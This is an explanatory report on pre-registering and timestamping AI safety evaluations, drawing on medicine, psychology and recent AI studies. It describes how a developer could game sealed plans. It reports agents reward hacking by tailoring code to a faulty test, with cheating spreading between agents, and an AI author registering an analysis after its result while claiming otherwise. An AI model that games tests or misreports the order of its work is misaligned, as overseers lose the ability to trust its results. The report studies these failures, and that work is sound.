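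Öztürk has applied the method to the project itself, often with unflattering results. On 8 May 2026, Öztürk registered a prediction that at least three outside contributors would respond to the draft format within two weeks. *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) reports that none did. Shortly before the deadline, an audit found that the public registry listed eight separate producers of claims when there were only two. Later, the registry's flagship record was demoted under stricter validation rules, and Öztürk left the failed record visible. In October, a test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text, missed four of its twelve registered outcomes, and the project published all of them.

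The project's criteria for its own success are a less clear example because the published version changed. The Manifund page originally set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for another evaluation framework to adopt PRML. On 29 August, Öztürk corrected the page, moving the deadline to 1 February 2027 and adding two other ways to succeed: one organisation requires PRML receipts, or one paid engagement closes. If none of the three happens, Öztürk will only maintain the project. Öztürk wrote in the correction that both changes were already in an internal decision record, and that a project about fixing criteria in advance should make such changes openly.

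The correction lets readers apply both the old test and the new one. But the new test allows more time and more ways to pass, and the same update describes adoption of this kind of tool as close to zero. Readers can't see the internal record or check when Öztürk wrote it. If the original criterion and each amendment had carried an outside timestamp, readers could have checked the dates, though they would still have had to judge the reasons for the changes.

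A public timestamp adds most when nobody outside the company supervises the test. An assurance firm objected that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which Öztürk considers the best objection so far. The objection is persuasive when an outside firm runs the test, because the firm has its own copy of the plan and the developer cannot change it unnoticed. It is weaker for an internal evaluation, where the developer may hold the only copy. The public may also be unable to see the firm's plan, and Öztürk's survey of case studies from Singapore found that readers could rarely work out the pass rule from published reports.

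### Four records from 2026

Pre-registered studies from 2026 vary widely in how much a reader can check. The four below are not tests for a release decision, but a developer's safety plan could have the same strengths and gaps.

*LuthorSQL* (2026), about a model that turns questions into database queries, has the weakest record. Its authors hashed each plan when they wrote it, but kept the plans in a private repository. Their commit times place most plans before the first result, some by only a few minutes, but no outside service recorded those times. For one experiment, they first committed the plan and results together, so even the private history can't show which came first. The authors disclose this and say they will use an external registry in future.

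In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models change their manner during long coding sessions. They released 15 planning documents with a list of SHA-256 hashes. In the redacted review copies, nine files pass the hash check and six fail, because the researchers replaced the author line with a placeholder after hashing. They report that all 15 originals pass and will accompany the public release. But a reader who has only the redacted files can't tell whether a check failed because a name was removed or because a threshold was changed. Hashing the author line separately, with its own salt, would have let the researchers hide the names without breaking the check on the rest of the file.

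Ding and colleagues state that the lock date at the top of a plan is the evidence that the plan came first. Thirteen documents have such a date, between 23 and 29 April 2026, and two are still drafts awaiting signature. The hashes would not establish the order even if all 15 matched.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four studies of how the software around a language model affects its accuracy. Xu and Chen registered the fourth on OSF but failed to commit one set of hashes before the first call in the replication stage. They logged this as a deviation and now treat all of that study's results as descriptive, although they had registered the analyses in advance. They gave up a lot over a missing record, but developers would be sensible to do the same, because a claim should become weaker when part of the evidence for the order of events is missing.

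*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds* (Panossian, 2026) has the strongest record of the four. The study tested whether two language models write more similar programs when they get a theory as explicit instructions instead of ordinary prose. On 4 August 2026, Panossian sealed the plan with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. The two methods have different weaknesses, so someone would have to defeat both to backdate the plan.

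Panossian then took 16 random bits from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a service of the US standards institute that regularly publishes fresh random numbers. The plan had specified which future number to use. The study had 16 pairs of slots, and each bit decided which slot in a pair got the instructions and which got the prose. When Panossian sealed the plan, nobody could have known the bits or, therefore, which 320 requests the study would send to the models.

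This is much stronger evidence that the plan came first than a timestamp alone, but it is not conclusive. Someone could have cheated by trying both formats in every slot beforehand, using 640 requests instead of 320, and later keeping the half that matched the bits. The sealed criteria did not favour Panossian's hypothesis, since the results met only 19 of 108. Three runs had to restart after the program that checks the stored timestamp files timed out, which was a small deviation from the plan.

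In the file-deletion test, a developer could seal the plan together with a list of, say, 5,000 projects, then let a later random number from the beacon pick the 299 to test. The developer could still try all 5,000 in advance, but it could not choose 299 in which the agent happened to behave well.

### What sealing cannot stop

The simplest way to cheat is to run the test first, write a plan that fits the result, and then seal the plan. A few days later, the developer publishes the old result as new. Checking the hash and timestamp won't expose this, because the hash matches and the timestamp is real.

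*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers register their plan before the models to be tested exist, so they cannot have run the tests first. This works for outsiders, who get a model only when the company releases it. A developer has its own model long before then, so the release date is little evidence of when the developer ran its tests.

Another approach is to write the plan's details into the record of the run. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), the software would not run unless it was identical to the frozen version, and it saved the address of the OSF registration before sending the model any questions. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for AI systems that do research, puts the plan's version and hash into the record of every run. It also blocks new runs while an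 amendment is a draft, unless the user explicitly chooses the older version. These measures protect well against honest mistakes, such as running the wrong version. But the developer controls the computer and could copy old results into a new record. Attested execution, in which hardware signs a statement of what it ran, is meant to reduce this problem.

A developer can also seal many plans and reveal only one. Suppose it seals 20 plans for the file-deletion test, identical except for the threshold, which runs from 0.5% to 10% in steps of half a percentage point. The agent then deletes files in one of the 299 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 1.58%. The verdict is undecided under the 1% plan, but the developer can reveal the 2% plan and claim a pass. A reader who sees only that plan will find a matching hash and a genuine early timestamp.

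Outsiders can't use OpenTimestamps to count how many hashes one developer submitted, because the blockchain contains only the combined root. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* keeps withdrawn lists on record and declares each withdrawal in a later sealed file, but those files are not public, so readers have to trust that the declarations are complete. Private OSF registrations eventually become public, but a developer could use several accounts or services. A better safeguard is for the developer to announce publicly, before the run, which hash belongs to the plan for a named test of a named model. The developer could still seal other plans, but presenting one of them as the plan for that test would contradict the announcement.

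Sealing a plan also does not make it precise. A developer can hash a claim as vague as "The agent will behave safely in nearly all tasks". PRML is stricter because it requires a metric and a number, but its example gives the metric only as "accuracy" and omits the model's sampling settings and how the grader reads an answer. Omitted details like these can decide the verdict. In Zhang's experiment, the wording of the judge's instructions did so for DeepSeek V3. A developer that had sealed the pass mark but not the wording could have tried every version, reported one that gave a pass, and shown readers a plan whose hash matched.

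## What pre-registration changed in medicine and psychology

Checking hashes and timestamps is worthwhile only if fixing a plan in advance changes what people report. Medicine and psychology have the longest experience of fixing plans in advance. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces compulsory registration to a 1997 US law, which led to the launch of ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, in 2000. By 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors required registration as a condition of publication. Psychologists followed in the 2010s, as doubts grew about published findings in their field. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, the number with statistically significant results fell from 97 to 36. PREP-Eval borrows pre-registration from these fields.

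### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence from medicine comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded at least partly by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment works. Only 2 of the 25 published later (8%) did. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

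The registered trials also suggest how the earlier rate could have arisen. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, which is close to the earlier 57%. This shows that switching outcomes could have produced such a rate, but not that the earlier investigators did it. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

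The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests. The registered trials are exactly the later ones, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so tougher comparison treatments don't explain the drop. Unpublished failures are also unlikely to explain it, because nearly all large NHLBI trials are published.

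Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the change. A clean experiment would have required a random half of the trials to register.

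### Registered reports and ordinary registrations

Some journals offer a stricter form of pre-registration called a registered report. Researchers send the journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. The researchers then register the plan, run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether the study followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not reopen the debate about the methods.

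Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in registered reports and in standard papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Chambers and Tzavella warn that the format may not explain the whole gap. Researchers who know the journal will publish any result may test riskier hypotheses, and the format may attract people who were already careful. Registered reports also combine an advance plan with outside review and a promise of publication, so the comparison can't show how much the plan contributed.

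To look at the plan alone, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports. They paired each of 193 ordinary pre-registered studies with an unregistered one on a related topic from the same year, and found almost no difference in the share of positive results. They contrast this with the findings of Scheel and colleagues and of Schäfer and Schwarz, who had mixed registered reports with ordinary registrations:

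| Comparison | Registered papers | Unregistered papers | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 152 found by searching for "test the hypothesis" | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | Random sample across psychology | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary registrations only | 193 matched by topic and year | 69% | 68% |

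The rows are hard to compare because the three studies counted results differently. The first two looked at one main hypothesis per paper, while van den Akker and colleagues included secondary results, which researchers have less reason to distort. Their estimate is also imprecise. If the true rate in unregistered studies is 68%, their 99% confidence interval allows a rate of about 55% to 79% in registered ones. Registration might therefore have a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as the gap Scheel and colleagues found.

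The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 compared with 116 in the unregistered studies. Researchers had based the sample size on a power calculation in 55% of the registered studies and 23% of the unregistered ones. Sample size could matter more for AI safety than the share of positive results, because a small safety test can easily miss a rare failure.

O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers and still found that the registered reports supported fewer of their hypotheses. This suggests that outside review and guaranteed publication may have more effect than the plan alone, although riskier hypotheses could explain part of the gap. In another study, 353 scientists rated registered reports as more rigorous than comparable papers. But Tim Errington,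 one of its lead authors, cautions in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* that nobody had randomly assigned the research to either format.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Ordinary registration may have had so little effect partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. The most thorough check in medicine is *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), which covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the trial's protocol, or with its registry entry if no protocol was available, and accepted any change that the paper disclosed.

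Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without labeling them as new, an average of more than five per trial. Such changes give investigators many opportunities to find a benefit by chance. The trials had planned about 12 secondary outcomes each. If those outcomes were unrelated, a useless treatment would have a 46% chance of at least one false positive.

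Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether each change made the treatment look better. They cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of this question. In those studies, outcome switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and *The Lancet* published 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose changed outcomes. The registry entries let outsiders find the discrepancies, but checking each trial took one to seven hours, and most readers never learned what the checks had found.

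Psychologists have found similar problems. *Psychological Science* awarded badges to papers with a pre-registration, but nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first 38 plans behind these badges. It excluded 11 because the final plan couldn't be identified or lacked basic details. Of the other 27 studies, two followed the plan fully, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 did not fully disclose at least one deviation. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12), which are also two easy ways to change a safety score.

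Some deviations are trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake, and disclosed it. But readers can judge whether a deviation is trivial only if they know about it.

Later reviews of more studies suggest that vague plans are part of the problem. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker et al., 2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked methodological details and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. Plans written with more comprehensive templates were usually easier for other researchers to carry out. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada et al., 2025) checked 100 pre-registered meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The typical plan covered 13 of 23 important decisions. Every paper deviated from its plan, with a median of nine deviations, eight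 of them undisclosed. These counts include decisions that the plan did not mention, so a vague plan raises the count.

A public register can also reveal studies that have not led to a paper. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a newsletter about negative results, Peter Clayson's team found 385 registered studies of electrical activity in the brain. Only 92 had so far led to published papers, and the other 293 may be unfinished or unpublished. Of the 92 published studies, 15 had fully followed their plans. Clayson thinks that busy researchers give little priority to reporting small changes to their plans, and he does not suspect fraud.

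### The retraction of a paper on replication

In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2023), Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues presented their high replication rate as a reason for confidence in rigorous methods. Neuroscience News described a six-year effort in which four laboratories discovered and replicated 16 findings, using pre-registration and large samples.

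Two critics, Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, challenged the paper. The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted it in September 2024, as recounted in the statistics blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper had stated that the work was pre-registered, but the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title were not. The notice also lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

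The retraction removes the paper as evidence that pre-registration and other rigorous methods produce high replicability, but it does not mean that the 16 findings are false. Prominent advocates of pre-registration helped write the paper, and the inaccurate statement still got through peer review at a leading journal. A registration protects little if nobody reads it, because readers see only the statement that it exists. An AI developer could make the same mistake by registering a set of tests, then basing the main safety claim in its system card on an unregistered combined score.

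### Does registering a test make it better?

Some critics doubt that pre-registration addresses the main problems in psychology, even when researchers follow their plans. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that registering a prediction does not improve a weak theory. If a theory is too vague to imply any particular result, researchers learn little about it from a failed prediction. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, considers practices such as pre-registration necessary but not sufficient, since even replicable findings may not produce cumulative knowledge.

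Devezer and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* that an invalid statistical analysis stays invalid after registration, and that an analysis chosen after seeing the data can be valid if the researchers properly account for how they chose it. In the file-deletion test, for instance, registering a plan with 299 tasks from only 13 projects would not make those tasks independent.

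Daniel Lakens defends pre-registration on the narrower grounds that it helps readers judge how severe a test was. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. The 299-task file-deletion test is severe, but if the developer secretly tries many versions and publishes the best, a false claim is much more likely to pass, and the published result may look the same. Lakens accepts that registration does not automatically make a test more severe.

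Rubin (2020), in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, replies that readers can judge a test's severity from a transparent account of the methods and data, without knowing when researchers made their plan. Rubin's example is a pregnancy test that counts as positive only if five separate tests are all positive, which is severe whether or not anyone registered it. But the reader still has to know that there were only five tests, and not thirty from which someone picked five positive ones. Open records can show this if they are complete. When AI developers withhold prompts and outputs, as they often do, outsiders can't judge the tests in the way Rubin recommends, and Lakens's argument is more convincing.

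*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2024) also distinguishes two meanings of severity. For the philosopher Deborah Mayo, severity depends on how often a test procedure would lead to a wrong conclusion. For Karl Popper, a test is severe if the predicted result would be unlikely without the hypothesis. Rubin argues that pre-registration can help readers judge only Mayo's kind, and only if researchers may not deviate from the plan after seeing the data, because allowing deviations makes the error rate unknown. This is a good reason for a safety plan to specify in advance what happens after a crash or an undecided result. Disclosing an unplanned change lets readers see the problem but does not restore the original error rate.

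### What carries over to AI evaluation

Comparing a registered plan with the final report could be easier for AI tests than for medical trials, because much of an AI test is code. If the plan includes the exact scoring script and exclusion rules, a program can detect many of the kinds of changes that COMPare's researchers had to find by reading.

In medicine, fewer positive results after registration could mean fewer false positives. AI developers usually hope their safety tests will find no problems, so if registration worked for these tests, outsiders should expect more failed and inconclusive tests rather than more clean results.

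The largest difference is that AI tests are easier to repeat in secret. Each of the heart trials cost more than $500,000 a year and involved many patients and staff, so investigators could hardly run one several times and report only the best result. A developer might be able to rerun a 299-task test overnight. For an agent with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing at least once would grow from 5% in one run to 51% in 14 runs on fresh tasks. The heart trials offer no evidence that registration prevents a developer from running the test repeatedly and sealing the plan only after a pass.

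Suspicious results are also easier to check when tests are cheap than in a large heart trial, because outsiders with access to the same system can repeat a registered test.

AI systems also change faster than journals can review research. The registered psychology papers in the matched comparison took an average of 258 days from submission to acceptance. In that time, a developer may have replaced the model it tested or changed the model's safeguards. Reviewers could approve a standing plan that the developer applies to every new version. But if the developer knows the tasks, it can tune its models to pass them, so the plan should specify how to draw new tasks and not just list the old ones.

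Registered reports may be a better model for AI than ordinary registration. An outside reviewer could approve the plan, and the developer could commit to publishing the result whatever it was. The reviewer would have to see the plan before the developer ran the test. Some journals offer a variant in which authors, but not reviewers, know the results when the plan is reviewed. Chambers and Tzavella point out that this variant doesn't stop authors from biasing their analyses, and that reviewers can no longer improve the study's design.

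## What pre-registered studies of AI safety have found

AI safety researchers have begun to register their plans too. Three of the four studies below tested other organisations' models, and the fourth tested a tool its author had built. The studies show what registration changes in AI research, but they provide little evidence of how well a large developer would follow a plan for its own product.

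### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial to test whether language models help beginners with biology that could be misused. The researchers randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

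The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website for dated research plans, before the participants started. The primary outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They registered a more detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun but before they learned who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using outputs of the NIST Randomness Beacon that the registration had specified before they were generated.

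Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task:

| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group finished the core tasks. The main finding was therefore that AI made no significant difference (P = 0.759, with a significance threshold of 0.05), although the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on the first core task (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the P value for that task was 0.025.

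Without a registered endpoint, the researchers could have led with that last figure and reported that AI helps novices. The figure would have been weak support for that claim because the task was one of four secondary outcomes, and a simple correction for testing four would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.10. Excluding people who dropped out also loses some of the balance between groups that random assignment creates.

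After the trial, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Comparisons within a task largely repeat each other, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. In another unregistered analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

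The headline null result is also weak evidence, because so few people finished the core tasks. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and chose a sample size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the share from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. By the standard approximation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as the trial had. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't settle whether AI doubled the odds.

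Registration could not prevent this, because the researchers fixed an endpoint that turned out to be too hard. But the plan lets readers see how far the results fell from the researchers' assumptions.

The trial deviated from its registration in two notable ways. The later analysis plan replaced the registered statistical test with an exact test, because the registered one relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare. After the trial had ended, the researchers also changed the primary endpoint by lowering the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little material to reach the original mark. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have picked a pass mark to favour either one.

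Interpretations of the result differ. In a set of lessons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, a trial co-author reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, because most experts had expected AI to help more. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Active Site puts more weight on the positive trend and is only somewhat confident that there was no large effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models will improve and people will get better at using them. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

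A lower estimate is reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial gives little reason to lower it for experts or for later models. A company citing the trial as evidence of safety would have to state that restriction. AI companies also had some involvement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was one of the trial's three funders and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

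### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents, each one session of a language model working on a programming problem. One of the tests for each problem was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

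Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Having an AI reviewer check the submissions helped only partly. It rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw one in the file also cheated.

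Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's repository. It fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each result. Amendments made during an experiment include a date and a reason. But Vaid will release the protocols only with the published article, so readers can't yet check that they were written before the experiments.

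Selective reporting is unlikely to explain the main result, because a jump from 4% to 94% is too large to produce by choosing among outcomes or exclusions. The pre-registered plans matter more for smaller effects and broader claims. For instance, Vaid states in the abstract that cheating generalises to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Cheating therefore seems to persist within a conversation but hardly beyond it. Vaid reports all three results in the paper but only the first in the abstract.

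The plans also separate confirmatory results from later ones. Vaid decided to pool the experiments after running them, and so counts only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory. The distinction matters because the estimated effect depends on how the experiments are pooled. One method gave an odds ratio of 119 for seeing an accepted cheat, and another gave 63.

The experiments covered six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid made none of these models, but owns shares in a start-up that builds simulations with many agents.

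### A failed prediction about fake citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* examines why language models often cite sources that do not exist. One explanation is that the models lack information about real sources. Another is that their training rewards answers that look well sourced, because evaluators seldom check. Zain Naboulsi, who paid for the study himself, compared open models built by others before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the main analysis, twelve versions of these models gave 43,200 answers to 900 questions.

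Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards fake citations, post-training should increase them most on questions where a real source exists but is obscure. He registered that prediction on OSF in May 2026, and it failed. Post-training raised the share of answers with a fake citation from 5% to 57% on those questions, but it raised the share about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. A second registered prediction held. Asking for citations raised the share from 34% to 74% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9% to 1% in raw models.

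Without the pre-registered plan, Naboulsi could have presented the general rise as the expected result. Instead, he answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models might invent sources just because they follow instructions more readily, and the study never changed the reward itself.

Naboulsi's paper lists 14 dated amendments and the evidence available when he wrote each one. One amendment added a rule for a possible result that the plan had not covered. Asking for citations also makes answers longer, so Naboulsi included a request for a long answer without citations as a control. In a pilot, the control produced more fake citations than the request for citations did. Under his first draft of the rule, no result could have refuted the hypothesis. The draft failed two reviews, and the final rule treated the hypothesis as having failed if the control had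 the larger effect. In the main study, the request for citations had the larger effect, by 28 percentage points, so the rule did not apply.

Naboulsi had accepted citations that an automatic check marked as real, but had committed in the plan to recording another amendment if more than 8% of them turned out to be fake. A hand check found that 8 out of 20 were fake, so he recorded the amendment, had the suspect citations judged again, and reported the results with and without the correction. The gap between how post-trained and raw models responded to a request for citations was 47.8 percentage points with the correction and 33.5 without it.

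The most serious deviation went unrecorded for months. The plan listed 23 models, but Naboulsi had tested only 12, and he noticed only after he had seen the main result. Nobody could have spotted the shortfall without the registered list. Testing fewer models cut the chance of detecting the predicted pattern from 97.5% to 73%. He then added three models from the original list, under a rule based on statistical power and not on the estimate so far. Although he made this change after seeing the result, it gave the prediction another chance to succeed, with the chance of detection raised to 83%, and the prediction failed again.

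### A positive result that disappeared

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested a home-built pipeline in which AI models review code for defects. Of the four studies, this is the closest to a developer evaluating its own product. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had each version of the pipeline review every file three times, for 24 runs per version. A version with one round of review found the planted defect in 14 runs, and one with two rounds found it in 22. If all the runs were independent, the P value would be 0.017. Another two-round version found the defect in 18 runs, compared with 9 for an outside tool, with a P value of 0.019.

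The runs were not independent, because a defect that is easy to find in one run is easy to find in the others. All three runs gave the same answer for 21 of the 32 combinations of file and system. Similarly, 299 tasks from only 13 projects are not independent tests of a coding agent.

Kwon therefore compared the versions file by file. The two-round version did better on five files and tied on the other three. If the versions were equally good, each of those five files would be equally likely to favour either one, so the chance that all five would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The P value for the comparison with the outside tool rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Correcting for the four comparisons Kwon made raises the smallest P value to 0.25.

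Kwon had registered the comparisons but made this correction after seeing the results, so registration did not cause it. Kwon therefore printed both sets of P values. Readers have little reason to suspect a late change that removes the author's own positive result. Because a late change that produced a positive result would deserve much more suspicion, a safety plan has good reason to state in advance what counts as an independent case.

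The corrected result is also not evidence that a second round is useless, because with eight files this kind of test can reach significance only if at least six differ in the same direction. Kwon calculates that a better test would need between 12 and 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs on the same files would not substitute for additional files.

Kwon did have to drop an explanation because of a sealed prediction. Kwon had thought the second round helped because each AI reviewer saw the other's list of defects. Under the plan, that explanation was wrong if a version that hid the list got similar results. The hidden-list version found 22 defects and the visible-list version found 18, so Kwon withdrew the claim. But the plan didn't define "similar", and Kwon had to decide what it meant after seeing the numbers.

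The timing of one plan is also uncertain. Kwon last sealed the rules for judging the outside tool 4 minutes and 17 seconds after scoring began, and the earlier versions are lost. Kwon found this in an audit before submitting the paper and marked the timing as unverified.

Departing from a registered analysis can change some results even when most of them hold. *IatroBench* (2026) measured how often language models cause harm by leaving out medical information. Its main result held for all six models under the analysis the paper used, but for only five under the registered analysis, which excluded empty answers. The exception was GPT-5.2 (P = 0.08). The paper reports both analyses, so readers can judge the change.

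### A registry for null results

Naboulsi and Kwon published results that disappointed them, but other researchers may not. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considers a way to address this in AI safety research. Researchers would submit their plans to a registry linked to a journal, which would guarantee to publish their results, including negative ones. This is similar to the registered reports used in psychology. Scher expects this system to save researchers from repeating each other's failures. Automated researchers might also combine thousands of small null results to predict how AI systems will behave.

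Scher nevertheless concludes that the idea is probably not worth pursuing. Writing up failures takes time, and publishing in a journal that few people respect brings little benefit. Reviewers could be doing something more useful. Some safety research would stay private, and a public list might draw attention to dangerous topics, either by including them or by leaving conspicuous gaps. Withholding a dangerous result from a registered study would also reveal something. Scher suggests easier steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers.

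The objection about quality is the hardest to answer. Scher points out that readers learn almost nothing from a report that a method failed unless they believe someone competent tried it. They learn equally little from a failure in a study too small to detect the effect. A registry could require a power calculation and a positive control, but somebody would have to check them.

AI agents may have made studies easier to write up since Scher's post, but they also create more to check. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under a human author's direction. It pre-registered nearly all of the studies that used other models. But one analysis was registered a day after its result existed, in a document that said the registration came first. The human author disclosed this and withdrew the document.

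Scher's case for a registry is stronger for developers' safety tests than for research in general, because a developer that hides a failed safety test may mislead its users about a risk. Hiding a failed research idea mostly wastes other people's time. A registry limited to tests that support public safety claims would also be much smaller, and developers already have staff to write up the results.

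### Speed, cost and exploratory work

A more practical objection is that careful studies take too long. METR notes that companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Participants got access to two new models partway through, so the trial's results cover a changing set of systems. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the trial.

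METR proposes running such trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quick tests before each release are reliable. This would work only if a developer can still act on bad results. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. METR also excludes cases where the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial.

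The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR argues that this is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, and estimates $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another. It sees the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place, but reaching 440 people per group would require more recruitment and more laboratory space.

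These objections apply far more to trials with human participants than to registration. Writing the plan is a small part of the work, and most pre-release tests are automated. Vaid fixed a new protocol before each of 17 experiments, and Kwon sealed eight documents for one small project. A developer with a week before release could still timestamp its prompts, scoring code and pass mark on the first day. An outside review of the plan would take longer, so the developer would have to arrange it before training finished.

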